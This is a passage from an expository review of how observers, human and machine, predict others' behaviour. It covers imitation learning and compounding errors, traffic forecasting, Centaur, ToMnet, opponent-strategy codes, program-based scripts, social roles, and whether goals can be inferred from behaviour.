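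The best-known remedy is to let the model make its own mistakes during training. Ross and colleagues called their version DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). They first clone an expert in the usual way, then let the clone act, record the situations it reaches, and ask the expert for the right action in each. They add these answers to the data, retrain the model on all of it, and repeat. The extra loss is then roughly uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T and the growth is quadratic again.

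In a racing game where the kart can fall off the track, plain cloning did not improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were much alike and contained no examples of recovering from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about 1,000 data points each, the kart no longer fell off. In a Super Mario game, the clone often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the data had no examples of what to do right next to one. The benefit was much smaller in reading handwritten words letter by letter, where accuracy rose from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent. In that task, a wrong guess affected only a small part of the information the model used for the next letter.

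DAgger needs an expert who will answer questions, and an observer trying to predict a stranger rarely has one. Nobody can stop a pedestrian to ask where they would have stepped next from a metre further left. But an observer who can keep watching doesn't need to forecast very far without a correction, because they can start again from the pedestrian's true position after each step.

### When the quadratic growth disappears

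*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, cloning reaches an error of order |S|H²/N, where |S| is the number of possible situations, H is the number of steps and N is the number of demonstrations. Because the error grows with the square of H, a task twice as long may need four times as many demonstrations for the same error. The paper also proves that being able to question the expert doesn't improve on this in the worst case. DAgger's advantage therefore depends on the problem being easier than the worst case, as the racing game was.

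When actions come from a fixed list, such as chess moves, the growth in error can disappear in some problems. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) attributes this result to Foster and colleagues, who obtained it in 2024 by training with the log loss. The 2025 paper shows that when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the system being steered tends to settle by itself after a disturbance. An error that grows by 10 per cent a step is nearly 14,000 times larger after 100 steps.

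Their proof uses two systems that the learner can't tell apart from the demonstrations. The expert keeps each system steady, but the behaviour that suits one would upset the other. Any smooth, predictable imitation that copies the expert closely will go badly wrong in one of them. The result applies to inverse reinforcement learning as well as to cloning if the learner has only the demonstrations, so inferring a reward is not enough to avoid the problem. Knowing how the surroundings respond to each action helps. The inverse planners in Baker's mazes had that knowledge because the researchers gave them the map.

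Other ways round the problem don't involve goals. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary cloning works well if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. In their simulations, errors also grew less when the model chose four or eight actions at a time instead of one. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both methods for continuous control.

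### Road traffic with and without destinations

Self-driving cars need forecasts that reach several seconds ahead, so compounding errors could be dangerous. Some forecasting systems, including TNT, its successor DenseTNT and the later MTR, reduce this risk by starting from candidate end points, such as the far side of a junction, and then working out paths to them. *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023), from the self-driving company Waymo, predicts movement one piece at a time, as a language model predicts text, without using candidate end points.

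MotionLM represents each half-second of movement as one of 169 possible steps (13 sizes forwards or backwards, combined with 13 sideways). It forecasts eight seconds, or 16 steps, for each road user. During training it is always given the true previous steps, which in theory can cause errors to compound when it forecasts from its own predictions. Seff and colleagues acknowledge this problem but found that it didn't prevent good forecasts. They suspect that the coarse steps help by keeping small inaccuracies out of the model's input. The short forecast probably also helps, because errors have little time to build up over 16 steps.

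The comparison used Waymo's public collection of 103,000 driving scenes, each 20 seconds long. Each forecasting model received one second of traffic and could predict six possible futures for the next eight seconds, with a probability for each. In the table, a higher precision score is better. A miss means that none of the six futures was close enough to what happened.

| Forecaster | Design | Precision, one road user | Misses, one road user | Precision, pairs | Misses, pairs |
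|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseTNT | Destination first | – | – | 0.165 | 53.5% |
| MTR | Destination first | 0.422 | 13.5% | 0.204 | 44.1% |
| MTR-A, a stronger version of MTR | Destination first | 0.459 | 11.6% | – | – |
| MotionLM | Step by step | 0.451 | 10.6% | 0.218 | 41.2% |

For single road users, the two designs performed about equally well. MTR-A had slightly better precision, while MotionLM missed less often. For pairs whose paths interact, such as a turning car and a cyclist going straight on, MotionLM had the best precision and the fewest misses of any system in the comparison.

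This comparison is close to the test needed for the second claim about intentions, because both designs predict the same movements on the same roads. Working out a destination first gave no clear advantage. But MotionLM's lead on pairs probably has little to do with destinations. MTR forecasts each road user separately and multiplies the probabilities, as if neither affected the other, whereas MotionLM lets each forecast influence the other every half-second. When Seff and colleagues removed this interaction from MotionLM, its forecasts put two road users in the same place 38 per cent more often. A destination-first system could model interaction too. The scores also date from 2023, so they don't show which design is ahead now. And a "destination" here is only where a car will be in eight seconds, so predicting it is very different from knowing where the driver is going or why.

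### People's choices in thousands of games

Predicting from goals is more likely to work in games of strategy, because the players' aims are fairly clear. In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) recorded 93,460 choices by 4,673 people in 2,416 games. In each game, the player and a stranger each picked one of two options, and a table showed what both would earn under each of the four combinations. Players didn't see their results until the end, so they couldn't learn from them as they played.

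The researchers trained a neural network to predict what share of people would pick each option, using only the eight payoffs in the table. They compared it with theories from economics, which assume that players want money and act on what they expect the other player to do. They tested every model on games it had not trained on. In the best-known theory, the Nash equilibrium, each player makes the best reply to the other's choice. In a *level-k* theory, people reason only a few steps. A level-1 player assumes the other player picks at random, a level-2 player assumes the other is at level 1, and so on. The more successful versions also allow for random errors and a dislike of risk.

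The network's typical error (the square root of its average squared error) was about 9 percentage points. The best of the theories that used the same settings for every game was off by about 13 points. The Nash equilibrium, which assumes perfectly rational players, was off by 40 points, worse than the 30 points from guessing 50:50 every time.

Zhu and colleagues then tried to find out what the network had learned that the theories lacked. They kept the theory but let neural networks set, for each game, how many steps players think ahead, how erratically they choose, and how erratic they expect the other player to be. This combination was off by only 10 points. Letting the amount of error in players' choices vary between games mattered most, because people choose more erratically in complicated games. In a follow-up with 500 new games, people took longer and felt less sure of their answers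 in games that scored higher on the researchers' index of complexity.

An observer who still assumed that players want money could therefore have gained nearly all of the network's advantage by also modelling when players make mistakes. This slightly overstates the theory's success, because if the amount of error can differ in every game, the theory can produce any figure from 50 to 100 per cent for the option it favours. It then only has to be right about which option players choose more often. The network also used information about what players wanted, since the payoffs were its only input.

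### Centaur

The largest attempt to predict human choices directly is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They gathered data from 160 psychology experiments on topics such as memory, gambling and learning, with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices, and rewrote it as text. They then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B further to predict each participant's choices, keeping its original parameters unchanged and adding 0.15 per cent more. The training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

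The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. They compared Centaur with the original Llama and with psychological models that were each designed for a particular kind of experiment. Centaur beat these specialised models in all but one of the experiments in the comparison. The table converts the average log loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to people's choices.

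| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A choice between three options, after training on two or on more than three | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, which the training data left out | 19% | 15% | – |

The last three rows matter most, because supporters of intention-level prediction argue that direct models fail when circumstances change. Centaur predicted better than models built on psychological theory when circumstances changed moderately. But it didn't learn to do this from behaviour alone. Llama had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, much of it about people and why they do things, and before any further training it predicted choices almost as well as the specialised models.

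Most of these tests give Centaur the participant's real earlier choices before each prediction, so its errors can't compound. Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur on its own, feeding its choices back to it. In a task with two slot machines, it earned an average of 54.1 points, against 52.8 for people, and explored the less familiar machine about as much as they did. In another task, its runs showed the same mixture of learning styles as the human participants. These results are good evidence that Centaur can simulate a population, but weaker evidence that it can predict a particular person many choices ahead.

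Critics object mainly to the claim that Centaur models human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to being a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it doesn't propose any mechanism by which people think. The paper adds that Centaur would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not the data came from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that a system that thinks and one that doesn't could produce the same outputs, so matching people's choices can't show that Centaur works as people do. Both objections seem right insofar as Centaur's makers want to explain the mind. They weaken the case for direct prediction much less, because its supporters never promised an explanation.

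One of Binz and colleagues' own results is more awkward for that case. They used an earlier study in which participants had to predict the moves of either a person or an artificial agent in economic games. When Centaur took the participants' place, it was right 64 per cent of the time about people and 35 per cent about the artificial agent. The researchers count this in Centaur's favour because the human participants also found the artificial agent harder to predict. But Centaur would have been little help to an observer who wanted to predict the artificial agent's moves.

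Binz and colleagues also showed that a short, readable rule can sometimes fit the data about as well as Centaur. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, read the data and proposed that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. On a measure of fit where lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5. Centaur was most useful here for showing what the rule had missed. The researchers looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule didn't, and found that people sometimes followed a reliable expert against the majority. A revised rule, which took a weighted average of the two considerations, scored 71.7.

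### ToMnet, a mixed case

An older system shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model represents goals. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues trained a network called ToMnet to watch unfamiliar agents in small grid worlds and predict their behaviour. They wanted it to learn to model others from experience instead of relying on a hand-written planner.

ToMnet has three parts. The *character network* condenses records of what an agent did in earlier episodes into a short list of numbers. The *mental-state network* does the same for what the agent has done so far in the current episode. The *prediction network* uses both summaries and the current layout of the grid to predict the agent's next action, which objects the agent will take, and where it will spend its time. Because ToMnet trains on many agents, it learns both what agents tend to do and how to adjust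 quickly to a new one.

The early tests used simple agents. The first moved at random according to fixed odds, and ToMnet's predictions came close to the best that Bayes' rule allows. The next agents each wanted one of four coloured objects and planned the best route to it, although a fifth of them were penalised so heavily for each step that they usually took whatever was nearest. If an agent had gone out of its way for the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the orange one again from anywhere in a new grid. If the agent had taken the closest object, ToMnet predicted that it would do the same next time. An inverse planner would make much the same predictions, but ToMnet had no built-in planner or assumption that agents have goals.

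Harder tests used agents that were neural networks. Some were blind, some could see a small area but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet trained on 120 of these agents and then predicted the actions of 120 others. Without either summary, its log loss for the next action was 1.12, equivalent to giving the true action a probability of about 33 per cent. With both summaries it was 0.73, or about 48 per cent. When the researchers swapped in summaries from other agents, the loss rose to 2.02, worse than the 1.61 from guessing evenly among the five possible actions. ToMnet's predictions therefore relied on information specific to each agent.

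Rabinowitz and colleagues also adapted a classic test of whether children understand false beliefs. An agent saw its target object, then left to complete another task. In some trials, the object moved while out of the agent's sight. The agent still tended to head back to the old location, as a person with a false belief would. ToMnet, which received the whole grid as input, predicted this. Its predictions showed the same pattern even when objects had never moved during its training, but they somewhat overestimated how much changes outside an agent's view would affect its behaviour.

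In these tests ToMnet learned only from behaviour, which makes it a direct predictor. (A later version also learned to predict what agents believed, but the researchers trained it on the agents' own reports of their beliefs, which observers of people can seldom get.) ToMnet's summaries of goal-seeking agents grouped them by the object they preferred. It had been trained to predict, among other things, which object the agent would take, which in these grids is nearly the same as the agent's goal, but the same grouping appeared when it was trained to predict only the next action.

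Other summaries had nothing to do with goals. Among the agents that could see but not remember, ToMnet separated two groups that the researchers hadn't known about. One group explored by keeping a wall on its right, the other on its left. Like the patrolling agent in the 5 by 5 room, these agents don't fit a list of destinations, but ToMnet could predict which way round each would go.

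## The case for something in between: strategies, scripts and roles

The wall-following ToMnet detected is a habit that covers many individual moves but isn't aimed at a particular goal. Some researchers think many of the most useful predictions are about patterns like this. They say an observer should describe behaviour more broadly than one action at a time, but can often leave out what the agent wants or believes.

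A driver who has to slow down in front of another car mainly needs to know whether the driver behind will slow down too or overtake. She doesn't need to know the exact angle of the other car's steering wheel, and the reason for the other driver's impatience may not matter either. Researchers have tried to capture this middle level with learned codes, routines written as computer programs, and social roles such as cashier or doctor.

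### Learning a code for an opponent's strategy

*Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) introduces LILI ("Learning and Influencing Latent Intent"), a method for a robot that repeatedly meets the same opponent or partner. LILI assumes that the other agent keeps to one strategy during each encounter and may change it before the next, partly in response to what the robot did. A commuter might follow a self-driving car one morning, see it brake for no apparent reason, and overtake it the next day.

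The robot never observes the strategy itself. It has only a record of the last encounter, which contains the situations it was in, the actions it took and the rewards it received. A small neural network, the *encoder*, condenses this record into eight numbers, z, which stand for the strategy the other agent will use next time. This is the latent strategy. A second network, the *decoder*, takes z together with the robot's current situation s and action a, and predicts the robot's next situation s′ and its reward r. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

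Σ log p(s′, r | s, a, z), where z = encoder(record of the previous encounter).

The sum runs over every step of every recorded encounter after the first. If z leaves out something about the opponent that affects the robot, the decoder's predictions get worse, so training favours codes that include it. z can omit anything about the opponent that doesn't affect the robot. Nobody has to label the strategies or specify how many there are.

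The third part is a policy that chooses the robot's actions on the basis of both the situation and z. Reinforcement learning adjusts this policy to maximise

Σ γⁱ × (expected total reward in encounter i),

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later encounters count for less. Because the sum covers many encounters, the robot can gain by accepting a slightly worse result today if that leads the opponent to a more convenient strategy tomorrow. Xie and colleagues also trained a version "without influence", which maximises only the reward from the current encounter.

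In one of their simulations, the robot has to get close to a hidden target on a circle. If the robot finishes inside the circle, the target moves about 11 degrees clockwise before the next encounter. If it finishes outside, the target moves the same distance anticlockwise. The version without influence learned to reach the target wherever the target went. The full version learned to sometimes stop short and sometimes overshoot, which kept the target moving back and forth near the robot's starting point and made every trip short. An older method that also learned a code, but assumed that the robot had no effect on the target, ended up moving to the centre of the circle.

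### Robot air hockey

Xie and colleagues then used two real robot arms, one to shoot an air-hockey puck and one to block it. The shooter always aimed away from where the blocker had last blocked. The blocker was not told where the next shot would go. The table's figures for robot opponents, except the one for random movement, come from the last 100 shots of training.

| Blocker | Opponent | Shots blocked |
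|---|---|---|
| Random movement | Robot | 18% |
| Learner with no model of the opponent | Robot | 44% |
| LILI | Robot | 91% |
| Learner with no model of the opponent | Human expert | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| LILI without influence | Human expert | 29 of 40 (73%) |

The learner with no model ended up guarding one half of the table. LILI learned to anticipate the shooter's change of aim and also to cause it. The blocker earned a bonus for blocking shots on its left, and the shooter aimed left 41 per cent of the time against the full version of LILI and about a third of the time against the version without influence. The shooter could have aimed left at most about half the time, because it never aimed at the same place twice in a row.

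These results are good evidence that a short summary can contain everything an observer needs to respond well. An exact prediction of the shooter's actions would have had to cover the movement of all seven joints in its arm throughout the shot. The blocker only had to know whether the puck would go left, middle or right, which is at most 1.6 bits of information.

These results are not evidence that a summary works better than an action-level model, because none of the other methods tested predicted the opponent's exact actions. The comparisons were with the learner with no model, two methods that learned other kinds of code, and one that received the opponent's strategy directly. The shooter followed such a simple rule that a model trained on its past shots might well have learned it too.

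The result against the human is limited evidence because only one person played, and that person followed the same rule as the robot shooter. Xie and colleagues had planned to test the full version with people but found it too brittle. It had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which worked against the robot's precise shots but failed against people's less accurate ones. They expected that training against a less precise robot would solve the problem, but the pandemic had cut short their time in the laboratory.

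### People who react in different ways

Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, instead saw the problem in LILI's assumption that the other agent has a fixed rule for changing strategy. People don't all react to a robot in the same way, and the same person may react differently after an hour.

Their example is a game in which a person and a robot arm each add a block to their own tower, and the robot earns a reward if the towers match. Suppose the robot keeps choosing green blocks. A collaborative partner will start choosing green as well, a competitive one will switch to orange, and an independent one will ignore the robot. A robot that has learned to work with the first partner will do badly with the second. Parekh and Losey's method, RILI ("Robustly Influencing Latent Intent"), therefore estimates the person's current strategy and also the rule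 by which it changes:

next z = f_p(z, record of the encounter),

where p stands for the particular person, or for the same person in a different frame of mind. The robot isn't told which rule applies or when it changes.

Parekh and Losey tested RILI with people in two games. In a virtual game of tag, RILI learned from scratch to catch people who each chose their own way of avoiding it. In the tower game, the robot first practised with simulated partners and then had 30 rounds to adapt to a real one. RILI earned higher rewards than earlier methods in both games. Parekh and Losey also derived a lower limit on how well RILI should do on average with new people, but the limit holds only if those people resemble the ones it has already interacted with.

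Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model treated collaborating and competing as intentions a partner can have. RILI can respond to the same difference without a planner or any representation of what the partner wants. But it needs practice in the particular game, which the people in Kleiman-Weiner's experiments didn't need.

### Scripts written as computer programs

It takes almost no thought to cross a road at a green light, or to predict that someone else will. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* that many everyday interactions follow scripts like "wait for the green light, then go". A driver who sees somebody step onto a crossing can predict the next few seconds without knowing where the person is going.

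Their method, ROTE ("Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables"), represents an agent as a short computer program. A language model is given a record of the situations the agent has been in and what it did in each, and writes about 30 Python programs that might have produced this behaviour. Each program takes in the current situation and returns one action. It can also track which stage of a routine the agent has reached, such as looking for a toy or carrying one.

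ROTE then runs every program on the recorded situations and compares the results with what the agent really did:

P(program | record) ∝ P(program) × Π P(action | situation, program).

P(program) is the probability the language model assigned to the program's text when writing it. The product Π covers all recorded actions. Each program predicts a single action with certainty, but real agents vary, so ROTE gives the predicted action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the other actions.

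Suppose there are six possible actions and ε is 0.1. A program then gives probability 0.9 to the action it predicts and 0.02 to each of the other five. If two programs start out equally likely, and one predicts all of the last five actions correctly while the other predicts four, the first is now 0.9/0.02 = 45 times as likely as the second, or about 98 per cent against 2. To predict the next action, ROTE runs the programs on the current situation and combines their predictions, weighting each by its program's probability.

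Like inverse planning, ROTE uses Bayes' rule, but it applies it to programs that already produce actions, so it needs no separate planner. A language model writes new programs for each agent, so nobody has to list the possible programs in advance.

Jha and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot. When it picks up a toy, some programs have it tidying the toys in the bedroom and others have it putting them on the chairs in the living room. Once it places the toy on a chair, nearly all the weight shifts to programs that bring toys to chairs, and ROTE can use these to predict what it will do with the next toy.

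### How well ROTE predicted

The first tests used a 10 by 10 grid with walls and coloured blocks. Jha and colleagues wrote ten scripts to control simulated agents, and ROTE had no access to the scripts. Seven were patrols, such as following the outer wall clockwise or sweeping the grid row by row. In the other three, the agent visited blocks of different colours in turn, took one blue block to another, or carried a green block to a corner.

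Ten people then acted out the same ten routines in their own way. Another 25 people each watched the first 20 steps of such recordings and predicted the next five actions. A final test used Partnr, a detailed household simulator in which agents run by language models do chores such as washing a plate.

Jha and colleagues compared ROTE with three other methods. The first was behaviour cloning, which used a network much like ToMnet in the grid and a language model trained on recorded chores in the household. The second, AutoToM, uses a language model to propose goals and beliefs and then applies inverse planning. The third asked a language model directly what the agent would do next. The table gives the best accuracy of three of these methods across the versions and language models tested, along with the accuracy of choosing at random.

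| Method | Scripted agents, next ten actions | People, next ten actions | Household agents, next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 52% | 33% | 54% |
| Language model asked directly | 34% | 18% | 33% |
| AutoToM | 20% | 16% | 5% |
| Random choice | 17% | 17% | 5% |

ROTE also beat behaviour cloning in all three settings. In the grid, the behaviour-cloning network had trained on about 900 recordings of the same ten scripted agents, while ROTE had only the few steps observed so far. But ROTE's language model had already learned from an enormous amount of code, which probably included many programs for agents in grids.

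ROTE predicted people's single actions about as well as the 25 human predictors did, though the humans had some extra help from first seeing three other recordings of the same agent. With only 25 people, the comparison could easily have missed a modest difference. Results also varied by task. ROTE did better on repetitive routines such as "move up if possible, otherwise down". People did better on patrolling the grid clockwise and on several tasks with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

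The programs could also carry over to new surroundings. After observing a scripted agent for 20 steps in one grid, ROTE predicted the agent's next ten actions in a different grid, using the same programs and weights. It was less accurate than in the original grid but more accurate than every method it was compared with. A rule for following the outer wall works in any room that has one, so an agent's old moves can help predict its moves in a new room if the observer has found the rule behind them. This weakens the argument that only goals carry over.

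ROTE's other advantage is speed in long forecasts. Its first prediction takes longer than those of the cloned network or the language model asked directly, because ROTE has to write and check its programs. After that, it only has to run the programs again to predict further ahead, while a language model that answers directly has to generate new text for every step. As forecasts got longer, ROTE's running time therefore grew far more slowly than that of the methods that call a language model each time.

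### How far do these results reach?

Of the methods compared with ROTE, only AutoToM infers goals, and it did no better than chance at predicting people or in the household tests. With two of the three language models, it scored zero in every test. Random choice would have done better, so the most likely explanation is that AutoToM often failed to produce a usable answer. The comparison shows that ROTE works better than this particular system with small language models, but not that scripts predict better than goals when the observer has a good planner and an accurate map, as Baker's inverse planners did.

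The human data also favour scripts, because the ten people in the grid were performing routines that Jha and colleagues had designed as scripts. ROTE might do worse with people who choose their own actions, and the study does not show how much of everyday life is as regular as a patrol.

In the household simulator, ROTE predicted which of 19 tools, such as "pick" or "place", an agent would use next, but not which object it would use the tool on. It made one prediction per chore, just before the end. Its accuracy of 54 per cent is well above the 5 per cent expected by chance, but a correct prediction might be only that the robot will place an unspecified object in an unspecified location.

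Jha and colleagues also varied how strictly the programs had to follow the form of a finite-state machine, which has a fixed set of internal states. In the grid, where the scripted agents were such machines, a strict format made little difference. In the household, accuracy with the best language model fell from 54 per cent under the loosest instructions to 44 per cent under the strictest. The model sometimes generated states that an agent could not be in, such as charging its battery. With another language model, the strictest format had the highest accuracy, at 51 per cent, but that figure is too uncertain (its standard error is 7 points) to outweigh the first result.

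Jha and colleagues conclude that inverse planning may suit agents that pursue goals with only a partial view of their surroundings. They see behaviour as ranging from automatic to goal-directed, and suggest that a future system could learn how much structure to use for each task. Their evidence supports this position better than the stronger claim that scripts should replace goals.

### What a role can tell an observer

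ROTE needs observations of an agent before it can predict anything. A shopper can expect a cashier to take the money without having seen that cashier before. Dennett's intentional stance doesn't need past observations either, but the shopper may be relying only on knowing what cashiers do.

In *The Institutional Stance*, Jara-Ettinger and Dunham (2025) argue that people understand each other in two separate ways. With a *mentalistic stance*, which is close to Dennett's intentional stance, they use beliefs and desires to explain what others do when free to choose. With an *institutional stance*, they use roles and the rules that come with them to explain what others do within a social structure. The institutional stance lets people combine roles into models of whole groups. Given a judge, a lawyer and a witness, someone can work out who will speak when in a courtroom they have never been inside.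 People can also use this stance to create new roles or change old ones.

Jara-Ettinger and Dunham believe that the institutional stance appears early in childhood and has forerunners in other social species, but that only humans have it in full. They don't suggest that it replaces the mentalistic stance. An observer can predict from a judge's role that there will be a verdict, but may have to think about the judge's mind to predict which one.

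Reading times offer some evidence that roles guide expectations quickly. In *Roles guide rapid inferences about agent knowledge and behavior*, Baker, Dunham and Jara-Ettinger asked 300 people to read short stories a few words at a time, pressing a key to see the next words. (This is Aaron Baker, not the Baker of the maze experiments.) In one story, the reader puts a pack of gum and some money on a shop counter. Depending on the version, the cashier takes the money, the cashier takes the gum, or a friend takes the money. Whoever took the item then says "Thank you".

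Across three such stories, people read the closing words about 0.4 seconds faster when someone in a role had done what the role calls for. Later, 91 per cent correctly recalled who had done the expected thing when it was the cashier or another role-holder, but only 70 per cent did when it was a bystander. This suggests that some readers had filled in the person who usually does it, based on their memory of how such scenes go.

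A second experiment, with another 300 people, was about knowledge. Readers were slower when a fellow patient in a waiting room mentioned the ulcer in their stomach than when a doctor did. So an observer can use a role to infer what someone is likely to know, as well as what they are likely to do. In this case the observer still has to work out what is in the person's mind, and the role helps them do it.

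The researchers had planned to leave out readers who slowed down unusually at the important words, but they dropped this rule because slowing down was the effect they were looking for. The first experiment gives the same result with or without the rule. In the second, one of the two comparisons is no longer significant when the rule is applied. Both experiments measured what readers expected, and neither tested whether roles make predictions about real people more accurate.

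### Grouping beliefs under roles and norms

Roles and norms might also reduce how much an observer has to keep track of. After months of working with someone, an observer may have hundreds of beliefs about what that person knows, thinks and can do, and checking them all before every decision would take too long. In *TOMA*, Erdogan, Dignum and colleagues (2025) propose grouping these beliefs into a few broader concepts, such as trust.

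Their worked example is a computer program, A, that diagnoses patients together with a human doctor, D. One of A's rules is

Doctor(D) and MedicalCollaboration(A, D) → Trust(A, D).

Under one rule, A trusts D if D is a doctor and the two are working together on a medical case. A therefore trusts D before it has any record of D's decisions. If they later disagree about a diagnosis, A can accept D's view instead of bringing in another doctor. If A then sees D make critical mistakes, another rule removes that trust, and A's choice changes as a result.

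A can keep a similar summary of what D thinks of A. D might trust A only if D believes that A communicates well and has good medical abilities, so A checks whether it thinks D holds both beliefs. If A concludes that D distrusts it because D doesn't know what A can do, A demonstrates its abilities. Norms add further rules, which might include arguing when two diagnoses conflict, though high trust in the doctor can override that rule. Erdogan and colleagues suggest that values such as honesty and fairness could play a similar part, but leave this for later work.

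They also explain when grouping isn't worth the trouble. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, there are too few beliefs to need summarising. If circumstances hardly ever change, or decisions are rare, maintaining the summaries may take more effort than it saves. If things change very fast and accuracy matters, the summaries may be out of date. A broad label can also hide details that matter, such as a doctor being excellent at surgery but poor at reading scans.

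The proposal consists of logical rules and medical examples, with no experiments, so nobody knows yet how much computation it would save or how many mistakes it would cause. Trust is an attitude that one agent has towards another, so this approach still describes minds, though in less detail, whereas ROTE tries to do without them.

### Seeing other people as acting automatically

An observer who relies on scripts has to notice when somebody is following one. Ullman and Bass, in *The Detection of Automatic Behavior in Other People* (2024), argue that people do this constantly and that theories of social understanding have largely overlooked it. Their example is a coffee shop employee who asks a customer if they want milk. The customer doesn't wonder which beliefs and desires led to the question. According to Ullman and Bass, none did, because the employee is only following a script.

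In one survey, 2,962 people in the United States estimated the share of their interactions over the past week in which the other person had seemed to act automatically. The average estimate was about 45 per cent, but answers clustered around 30 and 70 per cent, and age, sex, education and occupation did not explain who fell into which group. Many of the examples came from shops and offices. Others involved family, such as a husband who keeps saying "mmhmm" while looking at his phone.

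In a second study, 1,566 people watched short clips from a set of 90 videos, including advertisements, news reports, lectures and video diaries. Some rated how automatic the speaker seemed, and others rated how informative, engaging, convincing or likable the speaker was. People largely agreed about who seemed automatic. When Ullman and Bass randomly split the first group in half, the two halves' average ratings of the videos correlated at 0.94. People judging automaticity took five to six seconds to answer, about as long as those judging the other qualities. Ratings of automaticity had no significant relation to how engaging, convincing or likable a speaker seemed, though speakers who seemed more automatic also tended to seem more informative.

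People therefore share a fairly quick sense of when someone is acting automatically. Ullman and Bass had no independent measure of how automatic anyone's behaviour was, so their studies can't show whether that sense is correct. They also didn't ask anyone to predict what a speaker would say next. Someone who can tell that a salesman is reciting a script still can't predict his next sentence without knowing the script.

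Automatic behaviour isn't quite the same as following a role. A bank's rules might require a clerk to want to help customers, in which case the role works through the clerk's desires. Ullman and Bass focus on cases where the observer doesn't attribute any desires. They suggest that people might handle these cases with ordinary theory of mind, by running their own scripts to predict other people's, or with a separate system for scripted behaviour. They think a separate system is the most likely, but say their data don't settle the question.

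A reviewer of their paper objected that the coffee shop employee may well have intentions, such as doing the job properly or playing a part in the script. Ullman and Bass accept that they can't rule this out, but they reply that such intentions would be extra assumptions that explain nothing further, and that anyone who wants to include them should show what they add. They also point out that what went on in the employee's mind is a separate question from what the customer thought about it, and the customer probably didn't think about the employee's intentions at all.

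### Is a script a goal under another name?

The same objection applies to ROTE. "Bring toys to chairs" sounds very much like a goal, because it describes an outcome, toys on chairs, that the robot brings about. If it is a goal, then ROTE is a convenient way to write down inferred goals rather than an alternative to inferring them.

This view has considerable merit. If someone moves a chair, a program that looks up where the chairs are will take the toy to the new place, just as an agent with a goal would. Some of Jha and colleagues' own scripts work out the shortest path to a block of a certain colour. These scripts contain both a goal and a planner, so a program that recovers one also recovers its goal.

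*On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* goes further and argues that people can't learn or apply rules about behaviour without first attributing mental states. Its example is somebody at an ordinary meal who doesn't eat the food in front of them. To learn a rule from this, an observer has to decide what kind of situation it was and which rule covers it, and that depends on whether the person is fasting, hasn't noticed the food or dislikes it. The argument is about human observers, and ROTE sorts situations without an explicit step for mental states. But its language model learned from text by people who constantly describe each other's wants and beliefs, so it may rely on such distinctions indirectly.

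Jha and colleagues raise the related possibility that a program that captures how an agent is disposed to act also captures its beliefs, even if nothing in the program is labelled "belief". This would be true if believing something means being disposed to act in certain ways, as some philosophers, including Frank Ramsey and Gilbert Ryle, thought.

An agent's goal and its script can lead to different predictions when something unusual happens. Suppose a toy is already on a chair. An agent whose goal is to have the toys on the chairs will leave it there, but one following the script "find a toy, pick it up, put it on a chair" may move it to another chair. Or suppose all the chairs are full. An agent whose goal is to clear the floor will try the sofa, but one following the script may stand there holding the toy because the script has no step for that situation.

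Many scripts also have no end state that could serve as a simple goal. An agent that moves left until it meets a wall, then right until it meets the other, isn't trying to stay at either wall. As with the patrolling agent in the 5 by 5 room, a reward function that covered this behavior would only restate the script. One household program that ROTE generated specifies no result. It chooses "explore" if that tool is available, and otherwise considers "pick", then "place", then "wait".

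Some of ROTE's programs simply restate goals and others don't. We can tell which by changing the circumstances until the program and the goal predict different actions. Jha and colleagues' experiments don't do this. The transfer test moved agents to new grids but didn't single out cases where the two predictions differ. In the household, ROTE had to predict only that the robot would place something, so "bring toys to chairs" and "clear the floor" would give the same prediction, even if one robot was heading for a chair and the other for the sofa.

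## Whether goals can be recovered from behaviour

As long as some chairs are free, nobody can tell by watching the household robot whether it wants the toys on the chairs or only wants the floor clear. Ng and Russell recognised this difficulty in their 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning, and more data doesn't always remove it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for several kinds of data used to infer rewards, many reward functions often fit equally well even when the data are unlimited, so the goal can't be identified. An observer who has inferred the wrong goal can still sometimes predict behaviour well.

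### Two goals in one corridor

Suppose a corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5, with a wall at each end. Every day an agent starts in cell 3, walks to cell 1 and stays there. It may want to be in cell 1, or it may want to get as far as possible from cell 5, perhaps because of a noisy machine there.

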